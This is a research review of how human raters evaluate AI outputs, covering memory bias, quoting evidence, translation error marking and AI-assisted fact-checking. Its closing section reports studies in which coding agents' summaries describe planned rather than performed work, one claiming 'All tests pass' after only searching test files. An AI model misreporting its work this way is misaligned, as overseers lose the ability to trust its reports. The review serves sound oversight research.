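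An experiment of that size would usually detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. There are two reasons not to treat the result as a refutation of structured recall. First, frame-of-reference training also failed, although two meta-analyses had found that it makes ratings more accurate. This suggests that something about the task or the participants left little room for any method to help. Second, Sirabian studied halo and general accuracy, while the successful studies mostly examined raters who had a definite reason to lean one way, such as a stereotype or news about the performance. Structured recall may have little to correct when raters have no such reason.

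Even so, the null result should lower expectations for structured recall. Most of the successful studies come from the same small group of researchers, and a thesis is less likely to be published in a journal if its result is unwelcome. A developer would do better to test the method on its own raters than to assume that it works.

A developer could easily run such a test by giving all the raters the same agent log, but telling half of them that the agent had scored near the top of its class and the other half that it had scored near the bottom. The raters would then sort a list of real and invented actions, as Evans's students did. If the two halves gave similar answers without any training, there would be no bias to remove.

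### Long sessions and known reputations

All these methods are for people rating from memory. They are of little use to a rater who has two short answers on the screen and can check a disputed detail in seconds. Marking or quoting the text is the more natural remedy there. The methods are more relevant to someone who has to rate a whole session after spending an hour writing code with an assistant or talking to one aloud.

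In a long session, what people see later may change how they remember what they saw earlier. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people rated three videotaped lectures. The first was average, and the next two were either both good or both poor. When people rated from memory after a delay, those who saw the good lectures rated the average one more favourably than those who saw the poor ones. The paper suggests that people tend to recall behaviour that fits their general impression of the lecturer.

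An assistant that recovers well in the last ten minutes could get a high rating despite a poor start. To prevent this, a developer could ask for ratings at several points during the session, or have people list what went well and badly in each part before they score it. Asking at several points is probably safer because it doesn't depend on recall. But it interrupts the work, and a person who has already given a favourable rating may be reluctant to lower it.

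Evans was cautious about using source-monitoring training after long delays. People might start to mistake familiar things for remembered ones, or become so strict that they report almost nothing. The first risk is serious because, as the word-list experiments showed, gist can produce false memories that people seem to relive. Telling raters to report only what they can picture would not exclude these memories. After a long agent run, it would make more sense to use a rater's memories to choose which parts of the log to open.

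Morabito and colleagues found that reputation can affect ratings even after a short session. If people reviewing agents behaved like Evans's untrained students, they would credit a highly regarded agent with 23% of the good steps it had skipped, and a poorly regarded one with 9%. Hiding the model's name would prevent some of this, but people often recognise a model's style or know which model their company has bought. A reviewer who knows that all the tests passed at the end has a similar reason to assume the agent worked carefully.

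Relying on a reputation can be reasonable. The experts' ranking in Evans's experiment was invented, but real reputations usually have some basis. A reviewer who can't remember whether an agent backed up the files may guess better by considering how good the agent normally is. But the developer already knows the agent's reputation and wants the reviewer's rating as new evidence. If the rating partly repeats that reputation, the developer counts the same information twice, and the agent's reputation improves because people already thought well of it.

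## Does marking or quoting the text improve ratings?

A rater who still has the output on screen can point to a passage instead of trying to remember one. Some researchers ask raters to copy an excerpt that supports their rating, and others ask them to highlight every error. Both methods produce cited instances, the particular passages or errors that a rater offers in support of a rating. Most of the evidence comes from people judging search results and translations.

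### Copying an excerpt

In a 2016 experiment reported in *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. One search was "dogs for adoption", with a short description of what the searcher hoped to find. Workers chose from four options ranging from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, they only gave this rating. In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported it. If the page had no useful text, they could type a set phrase instead, which they did about 10% of the time.

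Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared the workers' answers with official judgments from TREC, a US government programme for testing search systems. Some pages might have changed since TREC's assessors saw them in 2009, so one researcher judged 200 of the pages again without seeing the official answers, and agreed with 95% of them.

| Measure | No excerpt | Excerpt required |
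|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five judges combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The researchers calculated these figures without using the excerpts, so the improvement came from having to supply an excerpt.

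The reported figures are not quite consistent, however. A kappa of 0.61 means that two judges gave the same verdict on at least 80% of pages. With that much agreement, if each judge was right only 65% of the time, a majority of five could be right on at most about 78% of pages, but the paper reports 86%. For the excerpt version, the maximum is about 87% and the paper reports 92%. The researchers may have scored single judgments differently. All the measures favour excerpts, but the 15-point gain for a single judge may be unreliable.

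The cost also depends on who does the work. The researchers had planned to pay twice as much for the excerpt version, but paid five cents for each version after a pilot showed that experienced workers took almost the same time on both. Only 8% of workers were experienced, meaning they had completed at least 20 tasks, but they supplied about half the judgments. Newcomers took longer to get used to copying excerpts, so a developer who hires people for short jobs would probably pay more.

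Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analyse the same experiments at greater length in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. They use more than 10,000 judgments from both versions above and a third, so the paper isn't a replication. They also describe a 2007 study in which people took twice as long when they highlighted supporting phrases in film reviews. Those annotators marked several phrases per review instead of copying one excerpt, which may explain the difference.

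McDonnell and colleagues suggest that requiring an excerpt made people think harder and discouraged careless clicking, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as judging the page properly. They didn't test these explanations separately. Crowdworkers also choose their own tasks, and an extra step for the same pay may have put off the careless ones. If so, excerpts would help less with raters who are already conscientious.

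### What an excerpt lets others check

One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, and supported this with a passage that began "The dogs listed here all require a new home." Another worker rated the same page "definitely relevant". The first worker may have clicked the wrong end of the scale. Without the excerpt, the two ratings would have looked like an ordinary disagreement.

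The researchers built the third version of the task around this kind of check. One worker judged the page and copied an excerpt, then four reviewers saw both and could confirm or change the judgment. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. The paper reports that reviewers corrected 82% of the initial errors and introduced no new ones. The 82% must refer to the four reviewers combined, since it leaves only 4% of pages wrong.

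Even experts' judgments can be hard to interpret without excerpts. In a pilot with 70 pages, crowdworkers agreed with one of the researchers but not with the official assessors, and the researchers never found out why. The official records contained only ratings and a description of what each searcher wanted.

Excerpts work unusually well for judging relevance, because one passage can be enough to decide it. With factual accuracy, one passage can show that an answer is wrong but not that all of it is right. A rater who prefers the long canal answer could justify rating it "more accurate" by quoting a true sentence about de Lesseps. It would be better to ask the rater to quote the sentence in each answer that says when the canal opened. The rater would then have to copy both 1859 and 1869, and would probably notice that they differ.

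### Three ways to score a translation

Researchers in machine translation have compared overall scores with error marking on a much larger scale. Many comparisons use data from WMT, an annual conference where developers enter their translation systems in competitions.

In Direct Assessment, a person reads a translation and gives it a holistic score from 0 to 100 without marking anything. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) works the other way round. Trained annotators highlight each error, choose a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it major or minor. The annotators give no overall score. A formula calculates one from their marks:

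score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Under this scoring, the long canal answer would get −5 for the wrong year. The short one might get −2 for two clumsy phrases and win, however polished the long one was. But with six clumsy phrases, it would get −6 and lose. So the result depends on how errors are weighted as well as which ones are marked.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. They made exceptions, such as a penalty of only 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

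The formula penalises long texts, because more text leaves room for more errors. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that repeating a flawed passage would double its penalty, although the translation would be no worse. The usual worry about AI raters is the opposite, that they tend to favour long texts.

Kocmi and colleagues propose a compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters highlight errors and label them major or minor, but don't sort them into categories. They then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

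### Expertise or marking?

MQM annotators are usually professionals, whereas many people who give overall scores are not, so a simple comparison of the two methods mixes the effects of marking and expertise. Freitag and colleagues separated these effects by having crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking anything. A different group of professionals then used MQM.

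The researchers compared ten sources of translations for each pair of languages. Some were human translators, whose work should have ranked highest at the time. The table shows where each method placed the human translations:

| Raters and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores | 1st, 4th and 10th | 9th of 9 |
| Crowdworkers, overall score | 1st, 2nd and 5th | 2nd and 7th |
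| Professionals, overall score | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |
| Professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |

Professionals ranked the human translations highest without marking errors. Their full rankings nearly matched the MQM rankings, except for one swapped adjacent pair for German and one tie for Chinese. Expertise therefore seems to explain most of the improvement in these rankings, although each passage also had three ratings from professionals and only one from a crowdworker.

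The translation that came tenth in the original WMT scores was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, those raters used literalness as an impression cue, and professionals could look past it even when they gave only an overall score.

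The two professional groups agreed less about individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Some of this disagreement comes from using different people, and the comparison doesn't show which group was right. Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard and argue that it separates similar systems better. Their example is two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by 0.04 points on the simple scale and 0.29 on MQM, but the scales have different ranges. As a share of the spread among the machine systems, the gap is about 29% on the simple scale and 35% on MQM, so MQM's advantage is small.

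It is also easier to rank systems than to judge single outputs, because random errors cancel out over thousands of passages. A reward model is trained on individual comparisons, so for RLHF the disagreement over passages matters more than the near-identical rankings.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) found that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A rating method that ranks a machine translation above a human one may therefore now be right.

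### Marking errors, then giving a score

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator, using an earlier set of expert MQM ratings as the standard. Of the 78 possible pairs among these 13, ESA ranked 74 (94.9%) in the same order as the experts. A new round of MQM with experienced annotators did equally well. The ESA raters were bilingual speakers or translators with no special training in MQM.

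Direct Assessment matched the experts less often and placed the human translation in the second-best group. Kocmi and colleagues suggest the method may be more sensitive to fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors experts marked in the human translation. But the Direct Assessment scores came from a separate project with different raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking.

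The difference is also much less clear for individual passages. The correlation with the expert ratings was 0.21 for Direct Assessment, 0.19 for the new MQM ratings, and 0.23 and 0.25 for two groups using ESA. All four correlations are low, and the Direct Assessment raters, who marked nothing, did slightly better than the trained MQM annotators, who marked and categorised every error they found.

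The overall scores in ESA were more informative than the marks alone. When the researchers applied the −5 and −1 formula to the ESA raters' marks, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.24, and the rankings of systems also became less accurate. The formula's weights apparently did not cause the drop, since the weights that best predicted people's overall scores counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the usual 5.

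A better explanation is that raters don't mark every error they notice. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters gave the intact version a higher score 86% of the time, but marked the random words only 56% of the time. If raters who missed the damage still scored the intact version higher half the time by chance, then raters noticed the damage in about 72% of cases. They seem to have lowered the score for some errors without marking them.

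People mark errors more thoroughly when the score depends entirely on their marks, as in MQM, but MQM annotators still marked only 76% of the damaged passages. A developer who replaces overall scores with a count of cited errors would therefore lose some of what raters noticed.

Marks also vary a lot. When MQM annotators repeated the task two months later, they marked an overlapping part of the text in only about 29% of cases. The earlier expert group marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, while the new MQM group marked 0.53 in the same translations. Yet the two groups ranked the systems almost identically, so marks taken together can be useful even when no single set is complete. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators still scored much higher than software on a measure of overlap in WMT's 2025 error-marking task, at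 47% compared with 9% to 13% for the best automatic systems.

On average, an annotator's median time per passage was about 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. Kocmi and colleagues had no times for Direct Assessment, so they couldn't measure how much time marking adds to plain scoring. They estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much as Direct Assessment, partly because trained annotators charge more.

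### Two or more outputs at once

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, come closer to isolating the effect of marking. Three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They used ordinary MQM on one translation at a time, used MQM on two translations side by side, and simply chose the better of two without marking anything. The table shows how well the translators agreed with one another about which translation was better (Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa):

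| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, errors marked | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Side by side, errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Side by side, choice only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The same people judged the same pairs in the last two rows, so expertise can't explain the difference in agreement between the rows. That difference is mostly due to marking, and it is substantial for German and almost zero for Chinese. However, agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

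Annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time, and in 67% when they saw both. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved between translations that had never appeared together, perhaps because annotators had developed a clearer standard. But the one-at-a-time ratings were from 2023 and the others from 2024, so annotators' greater experience may explain part of the improvement.

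Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than MQM and ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Its main weakness was that raters often called the two translations equal. Marking may not be worth the money for a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better.

Showing two answers side by side draws attention to their differences. A rater who sees 1859 in one answer and 1869 in the other has a reason to look up the date. If both answers gave 1859, the comparison would give the rater no such reason and might even make the date look more reliable.

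In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked and scored one to four English-to-Japanese translations at a time. With three on the screen, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

The paper argues that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find mistakes in others. However, raters marked fewer errors per passage when they saw three translations (1.5, down from 1.9), and every system's average score went up. The raters may have been faster partly because they searched less thoroughly. They were also no more consistent when they rated the same translation twice.

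WMT has nonetheless moved in this direction. In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. For its 2026 conference, WMT planned to have human raters compare several translations at once, covering all submitted systems except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). It also chose contrastive ESA as the standard for judging automatic evaluation methods. Machine translation researchers, who have the longest experience of this problem, have therefore kept both the error marks and the holistic score.

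### Written standards for raters

A rubric tells raters what to look for or what each score means. Zouhar and colleagues tested one in a smaller experiment. Raters used either ordinary ESA or a version with fuller guidelines, an interactive tutorial, a colour-coded scale in steps of 5%, and a description of each score range. For example, a score of 65% to 80% meant that the translation needed light proofreading, and 25% to 40% meant a major rewrite.

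With the new version, the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Raters marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8 and took about 11% longer. They also liked the descriptions. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the rubric may explain only part of the improvement. The result still suggests that clear descriptions can make people look more carefully, and that they helped professionals who had already used ESA.

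More detailed instructions don't always help raters. McDonnell and colleagues began with specific definitions and examples for each level of relevance. Workers complained about the amount of reading and felt less sure which level a page belonged to. The researchers tried to clarify the difficult cases, but every new batch of pages produced more. They eventually switched to short instructions and everyday labels such as "probably relevant". They note that Google's very detailed guidelines for search raters still contain the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times.

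Raters of AI outputs would probably have similar trouble with a long rubric, especially since people revise their criteria as they see new kinds of mistakes. The descriptions in the translation study avoid some of this trouble because they are based on how much work an output still needs. A rubric for an agent's code could likewise have one score for code that is ready to use and another for code that someone has to rewrite.

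### Highlighting a chatbot's answers

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read pairs of answers to difficult questions about long documents. The annotators highlighted parts they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. Across 277 answers, they highlighted 1,303 parts they disliked and only 145 they liked.

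On 100 items that all four annotators judged, they agreed moderately about which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all about which exact words to highlight or why. The researchers consider this variety rather than error, since annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might accept each other's marks as reasonable. That is plausible, and the translation results show that incomplete marks can still add up to a useful judgment. But one person's highlights are a poor guide to everything wrong with an answer.

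The highlights were also less precise than "span" suggests. They averaged about 80 words by the paper's figures, often the length of a whole paragraph. A highlight that long could easily record an overall impression of the paragraph.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than a simple choice. Highlighting probably added little time because annotators already had to read a hard question and two long answers. With short answers, it could increase the total time by a much larger percentage.

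To use the feedback, the researchers had the original model rewrite the disliked parts one at a time. They then trained the model to prefer each rewritten version to the one before it. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score borrowed from chess) of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the annotators' ordinary choices. This 169-point gap means the first model should win about 73% of the time. The uncertainty is large, however, with a 95% interval for the gap of 4 to 247 points.

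This result doesn't show that highlighting made anyone's ratings more accurate. The two models also learned from different kinds of data, one from targeted rewrites and the other from pairs of independently written answers. The number of examples wasn't the main reason for the improvement, since the rewrites did almost as well when the researchers cut them to the same number. But the researchers didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human highlights, so the rewriting itself may explain much of the improvement.

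Detailed feedback has had mixed results with image generators. Katherine Collins and colleagues reported in 2024 that detailed feedback could produce worse reward models than simple ratings for a fixed budget. It helped in controlled settings where the researchers knew which attributes mattered. A developer can't assume that more detailed ratings will make up for having fewer of them.

### Reasons invented after the choice

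Requiring raters to quote evidence can be useful even when the quote isn't the real reason for their rating. The main objection is that raters may choose by impression and then look for something to quote. People can certainly do this, since in the swap experiment they justified answers they had rejected. But in the search experiment, accuracy improved even though the researchers ignored the excerpts workers copied. Knowing they would need an excerpt may have been enough to make workers read the page properly.

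McDonnell and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the combined judgments rose from 92% to 96% when they kept only judgments whose excerpts closely resembled another worker's excerpt for the same page. Workers who were right evidently tended to pick similar passages. If the overlap had come from careless workers all copying the first sentence on the page, filtering should not have improved accuracy.

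A computer can easily confirm that an excerpt appears in an output. Checking whether the excerpt supports the rating is harder but more important, because a rater can quote an accurate sentence to support a wrong rating. Raters also need a way to report that they found no errors, or some will mark harmless phrases as errors to complete the form.

Asking raters for evidence before the score might prevent some rationalising. ESA deliberately asks for marks first, and its designers expect them to influence the score. CH-Wang and colleagues also asked for highlights first. McDonnell and colleagues asked for a judgment and an excerpt in the same task, so workers could presumably look for the excerpt before or after deciding. None of these studies compared asking for evidence first with asking for the score first, so they can't show which is better.

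The indirect evidence is mixed. Listing errors before rating seemed to help annotators of AI outputs, but writing down reasons before rating misled the jam tasters. This risk is probably smaller when raters judge facts they can check.

A direct test could use pairs of answers that differ in one known fact, with a separate group of raters for each procedure:

| Procedure | What it would help to show |
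|---|---|
| Choose, with no request for evidence | How accurate raters normally are |
| Choose, then receive an unexpected request for evidence and a chance to revise | Whether looking for evidence corrects a choice already made |
| Choose, knowing that a request for evidence will follow | Whether expecting the request makes people read more carefully |
| Quote evidence, then choose | Whether the order matters |

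The unexpected request would work only once or twice per person, because raters would then expect it. The researchers would also need to save the original choice whenever someone revised it. If raters who looked for evidence changed wrong choices more often than right ones, the search would be worthwhile even if some of their quotations poorly explained their initial thinking.

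## What should an AI assistant show a human rater?

An AI assistant can do much of the time-consuming work of finding evidence. Suppose an assistant checks the long canal answer before the rater reads it. It could show a conclusion, such as "Probably inaccurate", or it could show what it found, such as a sentence from an encyclopaedia that dates the opening to 1869, and let the rater compare that year with the one in the answer. The conclusion is quicker to use, but if it is wrong, the rater has little to check it against.

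### The sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

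The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence was the share of remaining runs that produced that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

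The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 crowdworkers who judged them without help averaged 75.1%. A majority vote among several crowdworkers was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, though the appendix gives 84.7%. Both figures are lower than the AI's.

However, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the researchers could tell where it was likely to be wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%, slightly better than the AI alone.

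The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. The AI was also wrong about roughly 8% of the sentences it kept, so even perfect raters could not have raised the total above about 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

### Verdicts and quotations

Next, the researchers divided raters into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI's output. All the displays warned that the information could be misleading. The table gives results for the 280 doubtful sentences:

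| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, explanations and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
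| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures, given that the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with an explanation did worse than a coin toss. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that a wrong verdict made raters less accurate than they would have been on their own. Under-reliance, in which raters get a sentence wrong although the AI got it right, occurred to some extent with every display.

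Showing a verdict and a confidence level without an explanation also caused over-reliance. Showing a verdict alone, or explanations without verdicts, helped when the AI was right. Both seemed to do some harm when the AI was wrong, but the harm was not statistically significant.

Quotations may have avoided this harm because evidence can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the fact-checker finds on one page that digging began in 1859 and on another that the canal opened in 1869, but mistakenly calls the long answer accurate. A rater who sees only the verdict will probably accept it, but one who sees quotations from both pages can find the mistake.

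The evidence is stronger for the harm from verdicts with explanations (p < .001) than for the overall benefit of quotations (p = .023). Nine displays were each compared with no help, so the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is nearly one in five. Raters shown only quotations were also not significantly more accurate overall than those shown quotations, explanations and verdicts.

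Raters still over-relied on verdicts with explanations even when the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. All the displays also slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

These sentences were the hardest for the AI, so its verdicts were of little use. On easier sentences, its verdicts would mislead people less often. If raters responded to right and wrong verdicts as they did here, verdicts with explanations would work better than quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But once it was right more than about 76% of the time, the developer would do better to use the AI's verdict without a rater. This calculation is rough, since people would probably do better on easier sentences whatever they saw. Still, it suggests that showing raters the verdict is rarely the best option.

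### What changed as raters practised

To combine quotations with majority voting, the researchers needed more ratings per sentence, so they ran the quotation display again and let people from earlier rounds take part. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% probably came from practice, because the lower figure used raters from the first round. In a later round, raters without any help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The combined system reached 90.3% with their votes and 90.5% with quotations. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 91.3%, because the later round had fewer votes per sentence, but they suggest that quotations are needed to explain only a little of the gain.

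Practised raters may have learned to find the same sources themselves. The better raters may also have been more likely to come back, which the researchers could not rule out because they compared whole groups and did not follow individuals.

Showing these raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This makes sense because the AI was right only about 60% of the time on those sentences, and the better a rater is, the more accuracy they lose by following the AI. A developer who finds that a display helps new raters therefore can't assume it will still help them months later. The results may also differ for current AI systems, which are more accurate than a fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and probably make different mistakes.

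### Giving people the gist on purpose

Fuzzy-trace theory might seem to favor explanations over quotations. If people decide better when they understand what information means, an assistant should explain the meaning as well as give the details. Two research teams have tested versions of this idea.

In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) had 205 crowdworkers use Information Tracer, a tool that shows statistics on how a web link spread through social media. Each person judged whether one link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculated its statistics. Some also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what the numbers meant, for example that spreading on many platforms might be a sign of a campaign and that most links scored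 1 or lower on that measure.

People who read the extra explanation drew a sharper distinction between a link with no signs of coordination and two that looked more suspicious (p = .03 for the interaction). They also became more suspicious of a link that was high on only one of three measures. The researchers expected this, because in fuzzy-trace theory the simplest distinction is between "possibly a campaign" and "not a campaign". But if most such links are innocent, the explanation would produce more false alarms.

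The study had about 34 people for each combination of link and tutorial. It used only one link of each kind, so the result may depend on those particular links. The extra section also gave people more to read and more information, including typical values for comparison, so its benefit may not come from gist itself.

Quan and Chin compared the two kinds of summary more directly by having an assistant summarise people's own notes in either gist or verbatim form. In the second experiment, people spent points to uncover each piece of information and earned points for choosing the better of two options. Gist and verbatim summaries led to about equally accurate choices overall. Gist summaries had an advantage when the information came in random order, but the first experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two forms.

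People were also more confident with gist summaries, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Their choices were no more accurate overall, so they may have been worse calibrated. Early in their search, people compared the options systematically in 31% of cases with verbatim summaries and 11% with gist summaries.

These results don't contradict the fact-checking experiments, because people received different things:

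| Task | What people received | What they still had to do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sentences | The AI's verdict, its evidence or both | Judge the sentence, or just accept the verdict | Agreement with trained raters |
| Judging links | An explanation of high and low numbers | Apply it to a particular link | How differently people rated three links |
| Choosing between options | A summary of their own notes | Weigh the evidence and choose | Whether they chose the better option, their confidence and their search behaviour |

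Only the fact-checking assistant gave people an answer to the question they had to judge. A rater who sees "Inaccurate" can stop without checking further, while people who learn that a high number is suspicious still have to look at the number.

Jain and colleagues probably came closest to testing a gist display for raters when they showed explanations without verdicts. For the canal answer, such an explanation might be "Several sources date the opening to 1869." These explanations helped raters when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, but they did not significantly improve raters' accuracy overall. A short summary of the evidence may therefore be safer than a verdict, though these results don't show that it is better than the quotations.

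### AI-suggested error marks

An AI assistant can also highlight possible errors in the output. A highlight is partly a conclusion, because it implies that the phrase is wrong, but it also shows the rater where to look. A professional translator, for example, can often check a highlighted phrase in seconds.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark possible errors in English-to-German translations. Professional translators then corrected the marks and gave each translation a score, as in Error Span Annotation. The table compares their work with ratings made without AI marks:

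| Average per passage | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |

The AI marks reduced the total time by about 10%. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per marked error fell by more than half, from 71 seconds to 31, but this is mostly because the AI supplied error marks. A translator who accepted every mark without reading anything would also have a very low time per marked error.

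The lower scores could mean that the marks biased the translators, or that the translators had been missing errors. The assisted scores correlated slightly better with earlier expert ratings (about 0.29, compared with 0.24), which doesn't suggest serious bias.

When they had AI marks, the translators also agreed more with one another and, two months later, with their own earlier judgments. The marks may have helped them judge more accurately, or seeing the same marks may have influenced them all in the same way.

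To see whether translators were still reading carefully, the researchers repeated the random-words test from the earlier work on Error Span Annotation and left the damage unmarked. Translators with AI marks flagged the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for translators without them. But they scored the intact version higher only 76% of the time, versus 86% for translators without marks. The evidence on attention is mixed. Because the damage was obvious nonsense, such as a sudden mention of squirrels, the test doesn't show whether people would notice a subtle mistake that the AI had missed.

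*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested at Google whether professional translators would reject false error marks. The translators reviewed marks without knowing whether they had come from themselves, a colleague or an AI system. They left about 48% of the AI's marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of a colleague's and 81% to 83% of their own. They also added nearly two new marks for every one the AI had made, so they were not just approving its work. Reviewing AI marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

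The researchers also added false marks for serious errors to phrases that nobody had faulted. On average, translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The German rates varied widely between translators, with a median of 13.5% and one translator at 79%. The false marks were mixed with a human rater's marks, so the rates might differ for false marks among an AI's. Still, the result suggests a developer should check individual raters before giving them suggestions, because a few may accept almost any suggestion.

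Suggested marks can also favour some systems over others. Both the GPT-4-based marker and the translators who used its marks rated GPT-4's translations highest. GPT-4 may have deserved first place, but Zouhar and colleagues regard this as a sign of bias and suggest using more than one model to mark errors. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers with help from the same chatbot could have a similar problem, because the answer and the help might contain the same mistake about the canal.

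### Reviewing an agent's work from a summary

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report that gives the reviewer the gist of the session. The details are in a log that the reviewer may never open.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports on their work with the logs of real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. This is not a fault in itself, because a summary has to leave most things out.

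A bigger concern is that the summary may give the wrong gist. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of about 0.55). A reviewer could then form a fairly clear idea of work that never happened. The measure is coarse because most reports make few claims, and the study did not test what human readers believed.

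One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed only searches through the test files. Agents usually run the tests, so a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

A developer might use a second AI system to check such claims, but that system can also be wrong. The researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, look for evidence in the logs, and then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. They found support for 36 of the claims, while the model had found support for 66. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they judged unsupported, so a reviewer who saw only its labels would have been wrongly reassured about more than half of them. The sample included only claims that simple rules could not match to an action, so it doesn't show how often agents' claims are false in general. If the assistant also had to show the relevant line of the log, the reviewer could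 see that the logged action was a search and not a test.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people review the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies with 12 people each, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

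The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference.

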